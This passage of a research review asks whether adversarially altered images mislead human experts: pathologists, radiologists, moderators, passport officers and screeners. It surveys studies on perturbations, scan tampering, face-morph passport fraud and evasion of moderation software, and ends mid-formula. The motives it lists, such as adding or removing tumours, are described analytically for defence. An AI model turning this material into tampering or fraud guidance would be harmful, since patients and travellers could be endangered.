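The most direct test of small perturbations involved a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue samples. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network to recognise tumours in small images of breast tissue. They could then reverse its answer with the smallest possible change to pixel values.

A pathologist twice labelled the original and perturbed versions of 20 tumour images, chosen because they had fooled a neural network after perturbation. The pathologist found the tumour in 17 of the originals the first time and 18 the second, and in 18 of the perturbed images both times. A test with one person and 20 images would reveal only a large effect and would miss biases as small as those that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in the general public. The perturbations also came from an ordinary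 network, and such perturbations have little effect on people.

More recently, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, had an image generator redraw each X-ray while they adjusted the generator's text input until a disease classifier failed. No perturbation budget limited the changes to individual pixels, so the method falls somewhere between a perturbation and a content edit. It worked well on the software, lowering one classifier's AUC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from 0.79 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

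A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images from the atelectasis test. In a harder test, where the classifier looked for 15 conditions at once, the interpretation stayed the same for 73.8%. Pal and colleagues stress how often the clinician was unaffected, but about a quarter of the interpretations changed in the harder test. The generator may have altered visible signs of disease in some of those images. Doctors also sometimes change their minds when they look at the same X-ray again, especially if it might show several conditions. Pal and colleagues did not measure how often this clinician changed their mind about unaltered X-rays, so the cause is unclear.

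Neither team designed its images to mislead a doctor. A proper test would use a robust model trained on medical images to push scans towards a particular wrong diagnosis, then compare radiologists' reports on the altered scans with their reports on the originals. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### Perturbations that help people learn

The closest evidence comes from *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), which used robust models to make images look more like what they really showed, in an attempt to help students. It first tested this on photographs of 16 kinds of animal, each shown for 17 milliseconds. People named the animal correctly 75% of the time with the original photographs and 84% with photographs perturbed using an ℓ2 budget of 20. Ordinary photo enhancement, such as automatic adjustment of light and contrast, made no significant difference.

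The researchers then taught people recruited online to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into four categories, including melanoma and benign moles. Each person practised on 128 images and learned the correct answer after every one. For one group, the researchers chose easier images at the beginning and perturbed them to exaggerate the features of the correct category. The limit on the perturbations' ℓ2 norm started at 8 and shrank to zero before practice ended. A control group practised on unaltered images chosen at random.

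Everyone then took a test on new, unaltered images. The control group got 38% right and the assisted group got 47%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Talbot and colleagues call this a 72% gain because they measure improvement in the margin above guessing. Perturbations alone, without the easier images, raised the score to 45%. In a third task, separating benign from pre-cancerous colon tissue, the full method increased the margin above guessing by 33%.

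These results show that a robust model can find features in medical images that people can learn and use. Somebody might therefore be able to reverse the method, by making a harmless mole look more like melanoma or by giving students images that emphasise the wrong features. Talbot and colleagues tested neither. Their participants started with no knowledge of the categories, and an experienced dermatologist would probably be harder to mislead. It may also be easier to help students than to mislead them, because the exaggerated features did distinguish the lesions and so remained useful in the test. A student who had learned false features would do badly on genuine images, and a teacher might notice.

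The method could also accidentally teach people something misleading. With large perturbations, benign moles all began to look like smooth blobs, which hid how varied they are in real patients. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the perturbations might teach students to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin.

### Which details radiologists rely on

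A perturbation can change a diagnosis only if it affects something the radiologist uses. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) investigated what radiologists use by blurring mammograms. Blurring, though not a perturbation in the sense used here, removes the finest detail, and a radiologist who does equally well without that detail probably doesn't depend on it.

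Ten radiologists each read mammograms from the same 720 examinations and said whether each breast contained a cancer. For every reading, the researchers randomly chose one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, so they could not recall a sharper version.

Blurring made it harder for radiologists to identify cancers that appear as microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, but had almost no effect on their ability to identify soft tissue lesions, such as masses. Neural networks trained on sharp images did worse on both. For soft tissue lesions, the networks relied on fine detail scattered across the breast, mostly outside the areas radiologists had marked as suspicious.

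This helps explain why a faint, fine-grained perturbation can change a network's answer about a mass but not a radiologist's. Microcalcifications are a more plausible target, because radiologists need very small details to see them. But Makino and colleagues tested only the removal of detail, and false detail might still distract a radiologist who doesn't need the real detail. The evidence about cancers is also limited, because only 62 of the 1,440 breasts contained one.

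### Who could alter a hospital scan, and why

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS, a network that connects scanners, storage and radiologists' computers. An attacker could alter a scan in storage or on its way to the radiologist. Mirsky and colleagues tested this with a hospital's permission. They entered the radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to install a small device that gave them access to a CT scanner's images. They then scanned a medical dummy to confirm that they could intercept and change the result. The hospital did not encrypt images on its internal network. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said encryption was not common practice.

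This was one hospital in 2019, so it doesn't show how secure hospitals are now. An employee with legitimate access might not need to break in. Mirsky and colleagues preferred to have the scanner digitally sign each scan at capture, a remedy discussed later with the other defences.

They also list reasons for tampering. An attacker might add cancer to a politician's scan to make them withdraw from an election, alter a few scans and demand money to say which ones, or sabotage a medical trial. An attacker could also try to kill someone by removing a tumour from their scan. Most of these plans require access to a particular patient's scan at the right time, and an attacker with that much access to a hospital may have simpler ways to cause harm.

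Fraud is more plausible because the person submitting the image may already control it. Wang and colleagues point out that somebody could turn their own normal X-ray into apparent proof of illness for an insurance or disability claim. Tordjman raises the possibility of a lawsuit over an invented fracture. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) reports that health insurers are strengthening their AI defences against synthetic fraud, a category much broader than altered scans.

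None of the studies discussed here documents a real patient whose doctor acted on a maliciously altered scan. They describe laboratory tests, one authorised break-in and possible motives. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a doctor who found no trace of a reported tumour at a later examination might suspect a mix-up or an ordinary misreading long before tampering.

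### What the rest of the patient's record would reveal

Hospital radiologists usually have more information than the participants in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues argue that radiologists with access to earlier scans and clinical notes would quickly notice if a scan had been replaced with another person's, because the anatomy and medical history would not match. An edit to a small part of the patient's own scan is harder to catch this way, since the rest of the image is genuine.

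Wang and colleagues found some evidence that comparing images helps radiologists spot fakes. They took synthetic X-rays that a radiologist had accepted as real and showed each one to the same radiologist again, next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% to 84% of the time, depending on which model had made it. However, they knew that one image in each pair was synthetic, so guessing would have been right half the time. The real X-ray also came from a different person, so the test doesn't show how useful a patient's own earlier scans would be.

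A mammography examination normally includes two views of each breast, which provides another check. Somebody adding a tumour would need to make it appear in the right place in both views. The radiologists in the Zhou experiment judged images one at a time, so they could not look for this kind of mismatch.

Comparing a scan with an earlier one is more likely to expose a removed tumour than an added one. If last year's scan showed a large tumour and this year's shows none, a radiologist will want to know why. But a new tumour after a clear scan is plausible, since cancers do appear between scans. Doctors would be more likely to discover that an added tumour is fake through later tests, such as a biopsy that finds no cancer or a new scan that the attacker has not altered. By then, the patient may have had an unnecessary procedure or, if they are a politician, withdrawn from an election.

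The most dangerous case is an edit that removes a tumour from a patient's first scan, because the radiologist has no earlier image to compare it with. The same edit can also mislead screening software. A normal result gives the doctor no reason to order more tests, so the patient might learn of the cancer only at the next routine scan or when symptoms appear.

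## Could an altered image mislead a content moderator?

A small perturbation is unlikely to make a content moderator miss an obvious violation, but it might change a close decision. Nobody seems to have tested this on working moderators. A better-established risk is that an altered image misleads the software that decides which pictures moderators see.

### How an image reaches a moderator

Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules or the law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures about their moderation. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how moderation worked on Facebook in the first half of 2025.

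Software checks posts first. Some of it compares new pictures with ones that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes any that are identical or nearly so. Other software estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and may then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a moderator. The moderators' queue combines posts sent by software with posts reported by users, and gives priority to those that could do serious harm, are spreading quickly or are likely to break a rule. Moderators record which policy a post violates, and Meta uses these labels to improve the software.

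People can ask for another review if a platform removes their post or rejects their report. After that, they may be able to take the dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which considers posts that platforms left up as well as ones they removed.

Facebook removed 23.8 million unpaid posts and other items in the EU during those six months, 81% of them automatically. Nearly half were spam, and 66% of the rest were removed automatically. The table shows how this share varied across some of the policies most relevant to pictures, although the figures also include text and video.

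| Reason for removal | Share removed automatically | Items restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Violent and graphic content | 44% | 22 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Some restored items were appealed in an earlier period, so the last column is approximate. Few people appeal, and the restored nudity posts equaled only about 8% of all nudity removals.

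Platforms have since cut their moderation staff. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% without human review. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today also notes that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes the target more narrowly, as over 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year.

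Meta's employees and its management disagree about how well the company's moderation works. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees complained to the Guardian about "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance. Meta replied that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Both could be right, because software can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on difficult cases. An average over ordinary posts also doesn't show how well the software handles images altered to fool it.

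### How often the software is wrong

An error rate can measure either wrongful removals or missed violations. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. That figure covers posts the software acted on, so it excludes violations the software missed.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the same six months, the first to use a common EU template. Facebook's reported precision was 0.96, which would normally mean that 96% of the posts its software flagged did break the rules. Its recall was 0.52, which would mean the software found only about half of the violations. Instagram's recall was 0.73.

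Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.00, but software can score that high while missing half of the violations, because nearly all posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 broke the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would classify about 99.95% of all posts correctly.

These figures aren't reliable enough to rank the platforms. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements, which suggests that platforms calculate the measure in different ways. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight platforms' reporting. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but classified no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database.

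### Pictures that moderators never see

Platforms use software to choose which pictures most need a moderator's attention. If an alteration causes the software to classify a forbidden picture as harmless, the platform may publish it without showing it to a moderator, who would have recognised the violation immediately. In the German breast screening programme, by contrast, a radiologist reads every examination, whatever the software's score.

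The alteration only has to mislead a classifier, so this risk doesn't depend on any new discovery about human vision. A second error may also be possible after a picture enters the queue. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses language models to take posts out of the queue when it is sure that they break no rule. This gives moderators more time for likely violations, but a picture that misled the model could be taken out too.

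User reports can bring a picture to a human reviewer even if the software doesn't flag it. Facebook says that people review all notices of illegal content submitted under the DSA, apart from duplicates, which receive the original decision. Users submitted about 654,000 of these notices in the first half of 2025, and about 19% led Facebook to remove or restrict something. Reporting should become easier, because Meta has agreed to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). But reports depend on somebody objecting to the picture, and members of a group who share forbidden pictures with each other have little reason to report them.

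No platform figure shows how many missed violations were deliberately altered. Facebook's recall figure appears to show that its software already misses many violations that nobody has disguised.

### Would a person notice the alteration?

Researchers who design images to fool classifiers often claim that people can't see the changes. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim for six methods that have no perturbation budget. Three of the methods recolour a photograph, which makes them presentation edits. The other three redraw it with an image generator, one of which produces an almost entirely new picture. The results therefore don't apply to small perturbations.

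The researchers recruited 346 people online who had passed a colour vision test and a practice task. Each person rated 50 original photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), which produced more than 34,000 ratings. The researchers counted two sets of images as equivalent if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.2.

None of the six methods produced altered images that people found nearly as convincing as the originals. Across the six experiments, the originals averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, and the altered images between −0.52 and −1.69. The most convincing method left a gap of 1.1 points and fooled the robust target classifier on only 8% of the photographs. The method that fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of photographs, produced the images that people found most obviously altered. Subtler changes might have fooled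 a less robust classifier.

These participants had an easier task than a moderator would. They knew to look for alterations and had practised finding them, and half of the photographs they saw were altered. A moderator looks for rule violations instead. Strange colours might make a moderator curious, but people often filter their photographs, and an odd-looking picture doesn't necessarily break a rule. The study gives good reason to distrust claims that an alteration is invisible, but it doesn't show how often moderators would become suspicious.

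Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles pictures and text. It recognised about nine in ten altered images from four of the methods, but only 29% from the method that people found most convincing. Software and people may therefore tend to miss the same kinds of alteration, which would make checking with both less useful than it seems.

### How a moderator's job differs from the experiments

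Moderators almost certainly look at pictures for longer than the people in the 2018 experiment, who saw them only briefly. Public data on moderators' viewing times is poor. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on a notice of illegal content, but that includes time in the queue. In 2017, the Guardian reported that Facebook's moderators often had only about ten seconds to make a decision. That figure is old and covers one company, but even ten seconds is roughly 150 times as long as the viewing time in the experiment. The bias found in brief viewing may not last that long. Even for the much stronger perturbations designed on robust models, researchers have only tested viewing times of less than a second.

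Picture size is harder to compare. The pictures in the 2018 experiment were about 15 cm wide, while a moderator might view a picture as a thumbnail or at full screen. The platform may also have resized and compressed the file, which could partly remove a faint perturbation.

A moderator also has more possible answers. Facebook's report lists 14 named reasons for removing a post, and the moderator can choose to leave it up. A perturbation would have to affect which of these reasons seemed to apply. Some rules depend on facts that a picture alone may not show, such as whether a seller has permission to use a brand.

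Tiredness might make moderators more vulnerable. The effect in the 2018 experiment came mainly from quick answers, and a tired person working through a long queue may answer quickly. But tiredness also causes ordinary mistakes, and a perturbation matters only if it pushes those mistakes in a particular direction. The perception experiments were short, and none tested people after hours of work, as in a moderator's shift. The SCOOTER study took about 20 minutes, and the researchers put all of their attention checks in the first three-quarters of the images to allow for fatigue.

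### Clear violations and borderline ones

A weak bias has very different effects on clear and borderline cases. Suppose that a moderator forms an impression of how serious a picture is and removes it if the impression passes some limit. The impression varies a little from one viewing to the next, following a bell curve. Then

chance of removal = Φ(d),

where d is how far the average impression lies above the limit, measured in standard deviations of that variation, and Φ(d) is the share of the bell curve below d.

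If a perturbation made a forbidden picture seem 0.07 standard deviations less serious, the shift calculated earlier for the smallest perturbations in the side-by-side comparisons, the chance of removal would change as follows:

- For a picture exactly on the limit (d = 0), it would fall from 50% to about 47%.
- For a clear violation (d = 3), it would fall from 99.87% to 99.83%.

The perturbation would therefore prevent the removal of about 3 in 100 borderline pictures, but only about 3 in 10,000 clear violations. A perturbation strong enough to produce 58% in the comparison task, close to the largest effects in those experiments, would lower the borderline picture's chance of removal to about 39%. Moderators would still remove the clear violation 99.7% of the time.

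The real effect would probably be smaller than calculated. When people compare two versions of the same photograph, many sources of uncertainty affect both versions equally and cancel out. They don't cancel out when a moderator judges a single picture, so the moderator's impression varies more and the same perturbation has less influence on the decision. The calculation also assumes that a perturbation can change how indecent or violent a picture seems, which is a different kind of judgement from whether it looks like a cat.

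Borderline cases seem to be common. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labeled sample posts. A jump of about half suggests that many pictures could reasonably receive either label, though some reviewers may also have missed clear violations before.

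Disputes over moderation also show that a second judgement often differs from the first without any manipulation. Appeals Centre Europe overturned platforms' decisions in 70% of the 1,400 cases it reviewed in which posts reported for hate speech had been left up, according to Euronews (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed internally, according to the European Commission. These shares are weak evidence about ordinary decisions because people tend to challenge decisions that look wrong, and many of the posts were not pictures.

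An attacker with one borderline picture would gain little from a shift of three percentage points, because the outcome could easily depend more on which moderator reviews it. Someone who posts thousands of pictures might gain something. A weak perturbation would also mostly preserve the picture's appeal to its audience, which the strongest perturbations would not.

### Viewing pictures in grey or through a blur

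Some moderators see pictures in greyscale or with a blur, which attackers did not design the pictures for. Researchers have tried these changes because looking at violent or sexual pictures all day can harm people. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tested both with people doing real review work. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found a full blur difficult to work with.

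Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, recruited workers online to compare six moderation screen designs. Interactive designs, which let people uncover blurred parts of a picture when they needed to, reduced the emotional impact without making decisions slower or less accurate.

Neither study looked at deliberately altered pictures, so we can only infer the effect on manipulation. Greyscale should weaken an alteration that depends on colour, but it would leave altered outlines visible. Blurring removes fine detail, which might weaken a faint perturbation (a later section considers blurring as a defence). It could also hide the signs of a clumsy edit, especially if the moderator unblurs only the part that seems relevant to the rule.

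### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would need working moderators, real policies and pictures of known difficulty. Experienced reviewers would first sort the unaltered pictures, without a time limit, into clear violations, clearly permitted pictures and borderline cases. Researchers could use a policy on advertisements for alcohol or weapons, so that nobody had to look at more disturbing material than usual.

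The researchers would then train a robust model on past moderation decisions and use it to perturb each picture towards "permitted". A control version would have the same perturbation flipped, as in the 2018 experiment, and a third version would have no perturbation. Each moderator would see only one version of any picture, mixed into a normal queue, with the usual time pressure and option to ask a colleague. The moderators would have agreed beforehand to take part in research, but wouldn't know which pictures were involved. A separate panel would check that the perturbed pictures still showed the same thing as the originals.

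The main result would be the difference in removal rates between the perturbed pictures and the flipped controls, calculated separately for borderline and clear cases. Detecting a drop from 50% to 47% would take about 4,400 decisions on each version, or 44 per version from each of 100 moderators. The number needed would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same person, or about the same picture, tend to be similar. A large platform could collect that many decisions quickly. It could also run the pictures through its screening software to find out how many would have reached a moderator.

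## Could altered images mislead people who check faces, cameras and luggage?

A passport photograph that blends two faces can mislead both the officer who checks it and the face recognition software at the border. There is good evidence that this kind of content edit works. For surveillance cameras and luggage scanners, most of the evidence is about ordinary mistakes with unaltered images.

### One photograph for two people

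A face morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces, usually in equal parts. It is a content edit because it shows a face that belongs to nobody. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how the fraud works. Somebody with no criminal record blends their own photograph with that of an accomplice who can't travel freely, and submits the result with a passport application. An official compares it with earlier photographs of the applicant, sees enough resemblance and issues the passport. The applicant then gives the passport to the accomplice, who also resembles the photograph well enough to cross a border. Watermarks and special inks can't expose the fraud because the passport is genuine.

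Software accepts morphs for much the same reason. A face recognition program calculates how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A morph of two people can score high enough to match both of them. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from NIST, explain that a blend of a man and a woman would usually look wrong to an alert official, while a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much more convincing. Nobody knows how common morphs are. The cases that Ngan and Grother cite were discovered through traditional border and immigration checks.

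The officer and the software make correlated errors here, but these errors don't require misperception, because the photograph does resemble both people. Officers also find the task hard when the photographs haven't been manipulated. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on ID cards, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

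### Do people notice a morph?

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 people at a British university to act as passport officers. Each participant saw 49 pairs of pictures, a large photograph of a "traveller" and a smaller one in a passport frame, and decided without a time limit whether they matched. The researchers had not told participants that some passport photographs were morphs, which blended the traveller's face with another person's. Participants accepted 68% of the morphs that blended the two faces equally, compared with 8% of the photographs that showed a different person.

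The researchers then told 42 new participants about morphs, showed them examples and advised them to look for signs such as the ghostly outline of a second face. These participants, who could also answer "morph", accepted only 21% of the equal blends as a match. Individuals identified between 14% and 100% of these blends as morphs. Some who matched ordinary photographs perfectly were very poor at spotting morphs.

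A careful fraudster would remove the ghostly outlines from a morph. When Kramer and colleagues did this with photo-editing software, the benefit of training disappeared. In one test, 40 people tried to pick the morph from each of 20 pairs and were told the right answer after each pair. They were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did not improve. In another test, people judged one photograph at a time. Those who had read advice on spotting morphs were right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

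Kramer and colleagues also tested morphs in person. Students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each a passport-sized photograph and asked whether it was of the student. The participants then read the advice and said whether they thought the photograph was a morph.

| Photograph shown | Accepted as the student | Called a morph after reading the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
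| A blend of the student and a similar-looking person | 49% | 64% |
| The similar-looking person | 16% | 44% |

Participants were therefore three times as likely to accept the other person's photograph when the student's face was blended into it. Of the 470 people who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned computer manipulation before reading the advice. The advice helped somewhat, but an officer who performed like these participants would wrongly suspect more than a third of honest travellers.

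The success rate of individual morphs ranged from 0% to 100%. In most of the 19 pairs where both people presented the same morph, it worked noticeably better for one than for the other. This is a problem for fraudsters, who need the passport office to accept the photograph as one person and the border officer to accept it as the other. But the researchers had to form most of their pairs from only 48 students. Criminals who can search more widely might find a closer match, and can test the photograph on other people first.

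### Do professionals do better?

Professionals do somewhat better than students, but they still miss many morphs. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested 469 people from more than 40 countries whose jobs involve checking identities. Each person judged whether 400 photographs were genuine or morphs, with a trustworthy photograph beside each one for comparison. On average, they got 64% right, while a group of 103 students got 57%. When 410 professionals judged photographs with nothing to compare them with, they averaged 59%.

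Specialists in face comparison did best, scoring 73% on the pairs and 65% on the single photographs. The length of participants' training in comparing faces or examining documents made no reliable difference. The border guards' results may contain a misprint, because both scores match those of the "other" category to two decimal places.

The professionals missed between 32% and 39% of the morphs, depending on the type of image and whether they had a second photograph. (The figure in the paper's conclusion is close to 30%.) Without a second photograph, they also mistook 45% of genuine digital photographs for morphs, and 60% of genuine photographs that the researchers had printed and scanned.

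Overall scores are a poor guide to performance in this experiment because morphs were so common. Two-thirds of the single photographs were morphs, so somebody who called every photograph a morph would have scored 67%, higher than the average professional. In the paired test, 384 of the 400 pairs included a morph, according to the paper's breakdown.

Average scores in the paired test rose from 58% in the first hundred pairs to 69% in the last hundred, and Godage and colleagues conclude that training with many examples would help. But the participants saw their scores as they went along, so they may have simply learned to answer "morph" more often. They also saw the same 48 people repeatedly and may have become familiar with their faces. Scores did not clearly improve with single photographs.

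Selecting staff may work better than training them. David Robertson, who led the 2017 study, told a workshop in May 2026 that border agencies should choose people with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. His results suggest that agencies should also test those people on morphs, because people who are good at matching ordinary photographs may still miss them.

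### How well does software detect morphs?

Detection software has improved a great deal, but it still misses many morphs made by unfamiliar methods. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported on NIST's early tests of programs that examine a single photograph. When set to raise a false alarm on one genuine photograph in 100, these programs generally missed more than 88% of morphs. By August 2025, according to NIST, the best such programs could catch up to 100% at the same false alarm rate if they had been trained on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could drop to well below 40%.

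Programs that compare the suspect photograph with a second, genuine one are more consistent. At best, they catch between 72% and 90% of morphs, whichever software made them. They mostly check whether the two faces belong to the same person, so they depend less on the traces a particular morphing tool leaves. A border gate can photograph the traveller for comparison. A passport office that receives only the applicant's own picture has no second photograph to compare, although taking the photograph in the office would remove most of the opportunity for fraud.

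In May 2026, Ngan told the same workshop that one leading two-photograph program would catch about 72% of morphs with one false alarm in 100, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. She also reported that ordinary face recognition programs are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over the past seven years, the leading developers' programs have become much better at recognising people but hardly any better at rejecting morphs.

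One false alarm per 100 genuine photographs is a lot if morphs are rare. If one traveller in 10,000 presented a morph, the software would flag about 100 honest travellers and have a 72% chance of catching the fraudster. That is about 140 false alarms for each morph caught. Officers would have to judge the flagged photographs, and the experiments suggest they would often be wrong. Ngan proposed running the software in the background at first and investigating flagged cases later. NIST's current ranking, on its *FATE MORPH* page, uses a stricter limit of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs.

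### Hiding from a camera

Someone walking past a surveillance camera usually controls only what they wear and carry, and cannot alter the image file. If they want to fool a detector, a program that marks where people appear in the video, they might wear a printed pattern. A computer can design this pattern in much the same way as a perturbation.

At a distance, a camera loses most of the fine detail in a pattern on clothing. If a person 1.8 metres tall is 60 pixels tall in the picture, each pixel covers 3 centimetres, so stripes much narrower than that blur together. Video compression removes more detail. The pattern also has to work when the fabric folds, the wearer turns, the light changes or movement blurs the picture. A designer can test a pattern on many simulated views and keep only what works in most of them, but this favours large, bold shapes.

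A person watching the screen would therefore see somebody in conspicuous clothing. An intruder who also wanted to mislead the watcher would do better with an ordinary disguise, as Gilmer and colleagues argued about the checkpoint with a camera and a guard. These conclusions come from reasoning about how cameras work, not from experiments on security staff.

A pattern that fools the software could still prevent human review if staff look at the video only when it raises an alert, much as a forbidden picture may never reach a moderator's queue. An employee with access to the recordings wouldn't need a pattern, since they could edit a person out of the file.

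### Checking the faces that software proposes

Police forces and passport offices also use face recognition to search large collections of photographs. The software proposes the most similar faces, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them shows the person they are looking for. The main evidence about this job concerns the errors reviewers make with unaltered photographs.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated the check that Australia's passport office uses to find people applying under a second name. Participants had 18 seconds to compare an applicant's photograph with eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half of the lists included an older picture of the applicant, so always answering "not there" would have been right 50% of the time. The 24 passport staff who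 did this check in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as a group of 48 untrained people.

Seven specialist examiners got 69% right. They overlooked the applicant as often as the other groups did, but were much less likely to choose the wrong face. Among the passport employees, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to years of service. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on the same kind of test.

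Face recognition software makes the reviewer's job harder by finding people who look very alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, using pairs of different people whom commercial programs had wrongly matched. The 801 untrained participants judged one pair at a time, without knowing what the software had decided. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occurred only at lower security settings, and 21% of those that occurred even at a high setting. A higher setting removes the easy cases and leaves the reviewer with the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The rate at which participants accepted false matches also differed between the four programs tested, although the programs were about equally accurate on their own.

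The stricter setting is still safer overall. In 10 million comparisons between photographs of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept 850. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 would produce 100, of which reviewers would accept 21, even though their error rate is higher at this setting. This is only a rough comparison, because Edakoth and colleagues used some of the hardest pairs at each setting but none of the very closest doubles.

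Human reviewers catch many false matches, but their agreement is only weak evidence that a match is correct when the software has searched a huge collection for similar faces. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match for some uses of face recognition. A fraudster who happens to look like somebody else can benefit when a reviewer accepts a false match, even without altering a photograph.

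### Why luggage screeners miss rare items

Luggage screeners search cluttered images for objects that are almost never present. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes how scanners colour objects by density, with metal in blue and organic material in orange. Most objects look partly transparent, so where items overlap, their colours change and their outlines blur.

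People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a mock luggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained staff, including radiologists and US airport screeners.

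*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives two reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They look at fewer objects in each image, and they are quicker to answer that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

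People's tendency to miss rare targets is difficult to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was showing them short bursts of images with frequent targets and then telling them whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

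This evidence all concerns ordinary human error, so any conclusion about altered X-rays is an inference. A passenger controls what is in the bag but not the X-ray file. Someone who gained access to the file could make a content edit that erased a weapon, and the screener would see as little evidence of it as the radiologists saw of a tumour that software had removed.

If perturbations work on X-ray images, which is unproven, they might have slightly more influence on a screener who rarely sees a weapon. In the earlier calculation for content moderators, a bias of 0.07 standard deviations barely affected decisions about a clear violation, which was three standard deviations above the limit for removal. Suppose that rarely seeing weapons makes a screener so reluctant to report them that a clear one is only one standard deviation above the limit for reporting. That reluctance would do far more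 harm than the perturbation, because it would lower the chance of reporting the weapon from 99.9% to 84%, while the perturbation would lower it only a little further, to about 82%.

Rarity is probably a greater concern at passport desks, because morphs already mislead people who are looking for them. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking photo ID were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the photos were mismatches. Morphs were far more common in Godage and colleagues' test, and the professionals still missed about a third of them. Officers who might see one morph in several years would probably miss a larger share.

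## When does a human reviewer catch what a machine misses?

A human reviewer catches most of what a machine misses if the two tend to fail on different images and the reviewer does not rely on the machine's answer. But an altered image can mislead both, and a wrong suggestion from the software can sway the reviewer even if the image itself has no effect on them.

### How often both checks fail

Suppose that software and a person both check every harmful image, and that an image gets through only if both miss it. The software misses a share p of harmful images, and the person misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same image with probability pq. In general,

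chance that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)),

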